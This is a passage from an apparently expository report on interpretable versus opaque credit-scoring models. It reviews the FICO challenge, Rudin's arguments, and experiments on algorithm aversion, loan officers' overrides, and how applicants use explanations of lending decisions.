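In the heart study, the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. The researchers used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had already had a heart attack. Removing two inputs that could reveal the diagnosis, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, lowered the AUC of all ten models by about 0.05. That drop was more than ten times the remaining difference between the best and worst models.

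The EBM also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the foundation model with the highest AUC took about 19 minutes. With one threshold for everybody, the EBM detected 75 percent of women's heart attacks and 89 percent of men's. The researchers reduced the gap to about 1 percentage point by editing the model's curves and giving each sex its own starting value. However, separate thresholds for men and women did the same for boosted trees, so reducing the gap did not require a readable model. An American lender could use neither method, because the law forbids it to treat applicants differently by sex.

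### The FICO challenge

The home equity data come from a 2018 FICO competition. FICO gave researchers about 10,000 records with 23 inputs and asked them to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. Two of the prizewinning teams built models that needed no separate explanation.

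Chen and colleagues' model won the FICO Recognition Award. Its accuracy depended more on how the inputs were prepared than on the form of the model. When the researchers gave other methods the same yes-or-no inputs, most performed about equally well. Logistic regression improved from 0.771 to 0.801, XGBoost from 0.782 to 0.800, and a two-layer neural network from 0.750 to 0.800.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original account, attributes the similar results partly to the data, because each of the 23 inputs already had a clear meaning. FICO had done much of the work of turning raw data into useful inputs, which a deep network might otherwise do. About half the borrowers in the data defaulted, far more than in an ordinary loan book, so the result may not hold where defaults are rare.

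An IBM team took first place with an even simpler model of two rules, each with three conditions. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that this model was right 72 percent of the time, against about 74 percent for the most accurate model. Judges with experience in the field saw the explanations without the predictions and had to guess what each model would predict. This scoring favours very short models.

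Two rules are enough to approve or refuse applicants, but not to sort them into many levels of risk. When Chen and colleagues tested the same rule-finding method, its AUC was only 0.621. A lender that charges different interest rates or often moves its cutoff would lose a lot by adopting it.

### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. When data is limited, a large number of models often predict almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

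The invented lender's two formulas, for example, give different probabilities but rank every applicant identically, and one of them has no interactions. With real data, many more models can't be ruled out, because measured accuracy varies by chance. With 10,000 test loans and 500 defaults, chance can easily move a measured AUC of 0.75 up or down by 0.025. Testing the models on the same loans makes differences easier to detect, but small ones can still be impossible to distinguish from chance.

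The argument makes a good simple model likely in some cases but never guarantees one. A set may contain thousands of good models that are all complicated. The set shrinks as the data grow, because a lender with millions of loans can detect differences between models that a lender with 10,000 cannot. The largest lenders are therefore the most likely to find that a complex model really is better. The set also depends on how much accuracy a lender is willing to give up.

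Even if an accurate simple model exists, Rudin says that finding it can require difficult calculations and knowledge of the field, and many organisations lack people with the training. Companies that charge for each prediction also have little reason to publish a model their customers could copy. The Duke team likewise said that FICO might not want to release a readable model even if it had one.

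### Text, images and transaction histories

Rudin's first premise applies to data with meaningful columns. A single pixel, word or card payment means little on its own, so a curve showing how each one affects the prediction would not explain much.

For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples. To identify a bird, such a network might find that the head resembles one sparrow's and the throat another's, and then add up the similarities. Because the network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer, nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, though harder to train.

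A lender could try the same with bank transactions by comparing an applicant's payments with those of past borrowers whose salaries had stopped. But a network may learn a pattern that nobody can name, and showing the applicant the matching example could reveal another customer's finances.

The lender could also use an opaque network to search for patterns and then turn the useful ones into columns. Rudin accepts opaque models for this kind of exploration. If the network responded to irregular salary payments, a developer could give an EBM a column that counts late or missing payments. Slope's payment forecasts work in a similar way.

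Nubank's results suggest that this would recover only part of the gain, because its network improved on a model that already had columns summarising customers' transactions. Some of the improvement may come from patterns that developers could describe once they knew about them, and some from combinations too complicated to put in a column. The fifth premise remains plausible for this kind of data.

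### Readability with hundreds of inputs

An EBM with 300 inputs has 300 curves, plus any pairwise interaction terms. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. An analyst could study each curve in turn but would struggle to understand the model as a whole.

Related inputs make the curves harder to read. Suppose a model counts late payments over both the past year and the past two years. It might add 1.5 to the log odds for a late payment in the past year and subtract 0.5 for one in the past two years. Someone whose only late payment was last month would get both, for a sensible total of 1.0. But a reader who looked only at the second curve could conclude that paying late lowers the risk.

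The lender can remove near-duplicate inputs or group related ones, as Chen and colleagues did. Their model had only 23 inputs, but they still thought users would want something shorter than the full model. Their software therefore adds summaries, such as that the model predicted default for all 594 past applicants with an average account age below 48 months. Chen and colleagues call these summaries rather than explanations because they describe a pattern in the predictions, not how the model calculated them.

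A model's size matters less when a lender writes a refusal notice. However many curves an additive model has, the difference between two applicants' scores is an exact sum of one difference per input, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The lender still has to choose a reference applicant and group the inputs. If the model includes terms for pairs of inputs, the lender also has to decide how to divide their joint effects, as it would with an opaque model.

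Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested whether people find interpretable models easier to understand. In their study, 168 people who worked in education used models with 33 inputs that predicted which students would fail, and 168 people who worked in real estate used models with 20 inputs that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

Each participant worked with an opaque random forest and an interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree. They had to predict the model's answer for a particular student or house and name the input that most affected that answer. On average, people did no better on either task with the interpretable models, and found those models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree chose the input at the top of the diagram, even when another had more effect.

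The interpretable models were nearly as accurate as the opaque ones overall, but the gap was wider in some parts of the ranking. In the housing data, the best opaque model classified 89 percent of houses correctly and the best interpretable model 88 percent. Of the quarter of houses rated most likely to reach the price, 85 percent did so under the opaque model's ranking and 78 percent under the interpretable model's. A lender that approves only its safest applicants should check for a similar gap.

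The survey results cast doubt on the idea that a loan officer will understand a model just because its formula is on the screen. The models in the survey had at most 33 inputs, and a credit model with hundreds would be even harder to understand. However, the participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and some misunderstood the question about the most important input. A bank's validator has more training and may have weeks to study a model, so interpretable models may still be useful to experts.

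## What explanations do for loan officers, managers and applicants

The opacity argument depends on the assumption that people would use a model more readily if they could see the reasons for its answers, which experiments only partly support. People often accept a model they know little about, abandon it after seeing it make mistakes, and are more willing to use it if they can adjust its answers. Explanations have helped some loan officers judge when to overrule a model, but have also led members of the public to accept wrong decisions.

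### Giving up on a model after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory predicted how successful business students had been, using facts such as test scores and work experience. Before betting, participants saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, 15 of their own, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

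People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if its forecasts had been more accurate than their own. They rated their confidence in the model at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among people who had not seen its results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves, although those mistakes were larger than the model's.

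The effect was weaker when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice the model's. The published test statistics imply that the correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first study but only 0.15 in the largest airline study, which had 1,036 participants.

Opacity cannot explain these differences, because no group saw how the model worked. The researchers told participants what data it used and that "thoughtful analysts" had built it, and most of those who knew nothing about its performance chose it. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two findings are compatible, because their participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

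### Letting people adjust the answer

In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between using their own forecasts and the model's, and some could adjust the model's forecasts within limits. The table shows how many chose the model in a laboratory study with 288 participants and an online study with 816.

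| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | Not tested | 68% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could change its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could change them by 10, even though 2 percentiles is tiny compared with the model's average error. Participants seem to have wanted some say in the forecast but didn't need much. Those who could make changes also predicted more accurately on average, because more of them used the model. In a third study, people who had adjusted the model's forecasts were more likely to choose an algorithm again after learning how well they had done.

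A lender could copy this by letting loan officers move an applicant's log odds by up to 0.1. At the invented lender's cutoff, an 11.9 percent risk of default, an officer could move the estimate no lower than 10.9 percent and no higher than 13.0 percent. Officers could therefore change decisions only in borderline cases. But students and online workers predicting test scores risk only a small bonus, so they may not behave like loan officers.

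### Lenders who could depart from a neural network

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service that uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay on time and displays a recommended credit limit as a single number. In late 2018 the researchers randomly gave half the companies a slider for adjusting that number. Many employers had previously restricted how far their staff could depart from the recommended limit.

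At companies with the slider, the gap between the recommended limit and the amount lent grew 18 percent more than at the other companies, and the share of customers' debt that became overdue fell 13 percent more. The improvement came from private businesses without social media accounts, about which the network probably had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly listed customers. Where several lenders competed for a customer, payments got worse, but companies with the slider also saw a larger rise in total orders. Some may have deliberately taken more risk to win sales.

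The researchers followed payments for only two months, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The experiment also cannot show whether control persuades lenders to adopt a neural network, because all 428 companies were already paying for one. The fact that so many were paying shows that an opaque score can be acceptable in at least one kind of lending.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in the records of a small-business lender. Loan officers added more to the profits from the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to put in a table, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the loans may explain part of the pattern.

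### Trust and warranted trust

Trust in a model is the willingness to rely on it, and it is warranted to the extent that people rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation can make people more willing to rely on the model without making them better at judging when to do so.

Suppose a model makes the right decision on 90 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer overrules it on ten. If she picks the ten at random, she will probably reverse nine correct decisions and one mistake, leaving 82 right. If the ten include six of the model's mistakes, 92 will be right. She disagrees equally often in both cases, so the number of overrides doesn't show whether her trust in the model is warranted. Her overrides improve the results only if more than half of them are correct.

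Researchers can test whether people follow wrong AI advice by deliberately including some. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) does this with loan requests and several styles of explanation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people judge each application on their own, then decide again after seeing the AI's advice. Comparing the two decisions can show who corrected a mistake after seeing the advice and who abandoned a right answer.

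Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to pay attention as a model improves, so the decisions they make with a better model can be worse. A bank that counts human review as a safeguard should check whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

### Showing loan officers the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the most direct test of explanations in lending, a field experiment in which human evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

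In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that evaluators who were shown the algorithm's rationale disagreed with it about as often, but more selectively, and were more often right when they did, much as in the example of the officer's ten overrides. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's highlighted factors seemed to contradict one another. The collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

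*1 + 1 > 2?* reports a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which explanations alone did not enable human evaluators to improve on the machine's decisions. When evaluators had both explanations and extensive information about applicants, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. The combination seems to have prompted them to reconsider overlooked features that could correct the machine's mistakes.

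Both results make sense if explanations are mainly useful for comparing the model's reasons with what the officer already knows. An officer who learns that the model refused someone for irregular salary payments can correct the decision if she knows that the applicant is a teacher with unpaid summers. If she has only the model's inputs, she has little to check the explanation against. These experiments are therefore better evidence that explanations can improve decisions than that they make staff more willing to follow a model.

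### When people avoid an explanation

People sometimes prefer not to know a model's reasons. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, describes a test in which participants decided whether a private American lender should grant one or both of two real $10,000 loans. They could look at an AI's prediction of default risk and an explanation of it. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports that the participants more often overrode the profit-maximising recommendation when the explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers.

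Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 if the borrower repaid. The second group was more likely to ask for the prediction. However, *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study, reports that this group was also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. It also gives this as a 19.5 percent increase, which implies that avoidance rose from about 45 to 54 percent. The effect faded when the explanation was purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, so participants were probably avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than explanations in general.

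The participants were not bank managers, and their bonuses were tiny. Still, the result suggests that a manager whose pay depends on loan performance might find an opaque model convenient. Some people in firms may prefer not to have explanations, contrary to the opacity argument's assumption that firms want them and cannot get them.

### What applicants do with an explanation

An applicant needs an explanation partly so that she can challenge a mistake. The Financial Conduct Authority tested this in an online experiment with 8,860 British adults, which Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) describe in *Credit where credit is due*. Participants imagined themselves as five different applicants, decided whether to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision about each, and earned money for correct answers.

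Of the five applicants, one was rightly approved, one was rightly refused and three were wrongly refused. In the first wrongful refusal, the algorithm used a false record of a debt collection. In the second, it based its decision only on a debt collection and left out favourable facts, including an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm had considered, how important each was, and whether it counted for or against the applicant. The third added sources and averages for those factors, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule.

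| | All available data | Factors considered | Factors with sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correct across all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Said the information was sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
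| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Explaining the algorithm's logic helped people slightly in the case with the false record, but it also made them more confident and worse at recognising faulty logic. People who saw the rule were the most likely to say they had enough information and the least likely to judge the decisions correctly.

People who saw the explanation learned some of its content. About 85 percent of them could name the most important factor, compared with 67 percent of people who saw only the list of data. But only 34 percent correctly described the algorithm's role in the decision, compared with 46 percent of those who saw only the list.

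Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. If the invented lender gave its refused applicant the formula, she too could add up her score of −0.4 and conclude that the refusal was correct, even if the formula gave far too much weight to a short credit history.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether explaining a decision is better than saying nothing. Three of the four refusals were also wrong, presumably a far higher share than in real lending. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80 percent without reading anything. The experiment is still strong evidence that a lender should test whether its explanations help people find errors. If it instead asks customers how they feel about the explanations, it could choose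 the worst one.

Customers' preferences are a poor guide for another reason. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that counterfactual explanations were unpopular with users, even though these explanations can tell a refused applicant what to change.

### What brings a model into use

Of the three possible influences, control has the best experimental support. In the laboratory, letting people make small changes more than doubled the share who chose a model. A human's involvement may also reassure customers. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and it made customers more likely to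 follow the advice, especially for riskier decisions.

The evidence on whether a model's track record persuades people to use it is mixed. Seeing a model make individual errors put people off using it, even when it performed better than they did. But a manager choosing a credit model usually sees total profits and losses, which may be more persuasive. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human underwriting. The humans did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. A result like this gives a lender a strong reason to adopt a model, but the experiment did not test whether the figures changed any manager's mind.

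Of the possible benefits of explanations, helping people use a model well has the strongest support and persuading them to use it has the weakest. This conclusion is tentative because little of the evidence concerns adoption by real firms. The field experiments took place at companies that had already agreed to use or test an algorithm, and the studies of people choosing between a model and their own judgement mostly involved students and online workers. A bank's decision also involves lawyers, validators and senior managers, who may need an explanation for reasons unrelated to their own trust in the model. A direct test would offer the same neural network to many lenders, give a random half of them a good explanation tool, and count how many in each group adopted the network.
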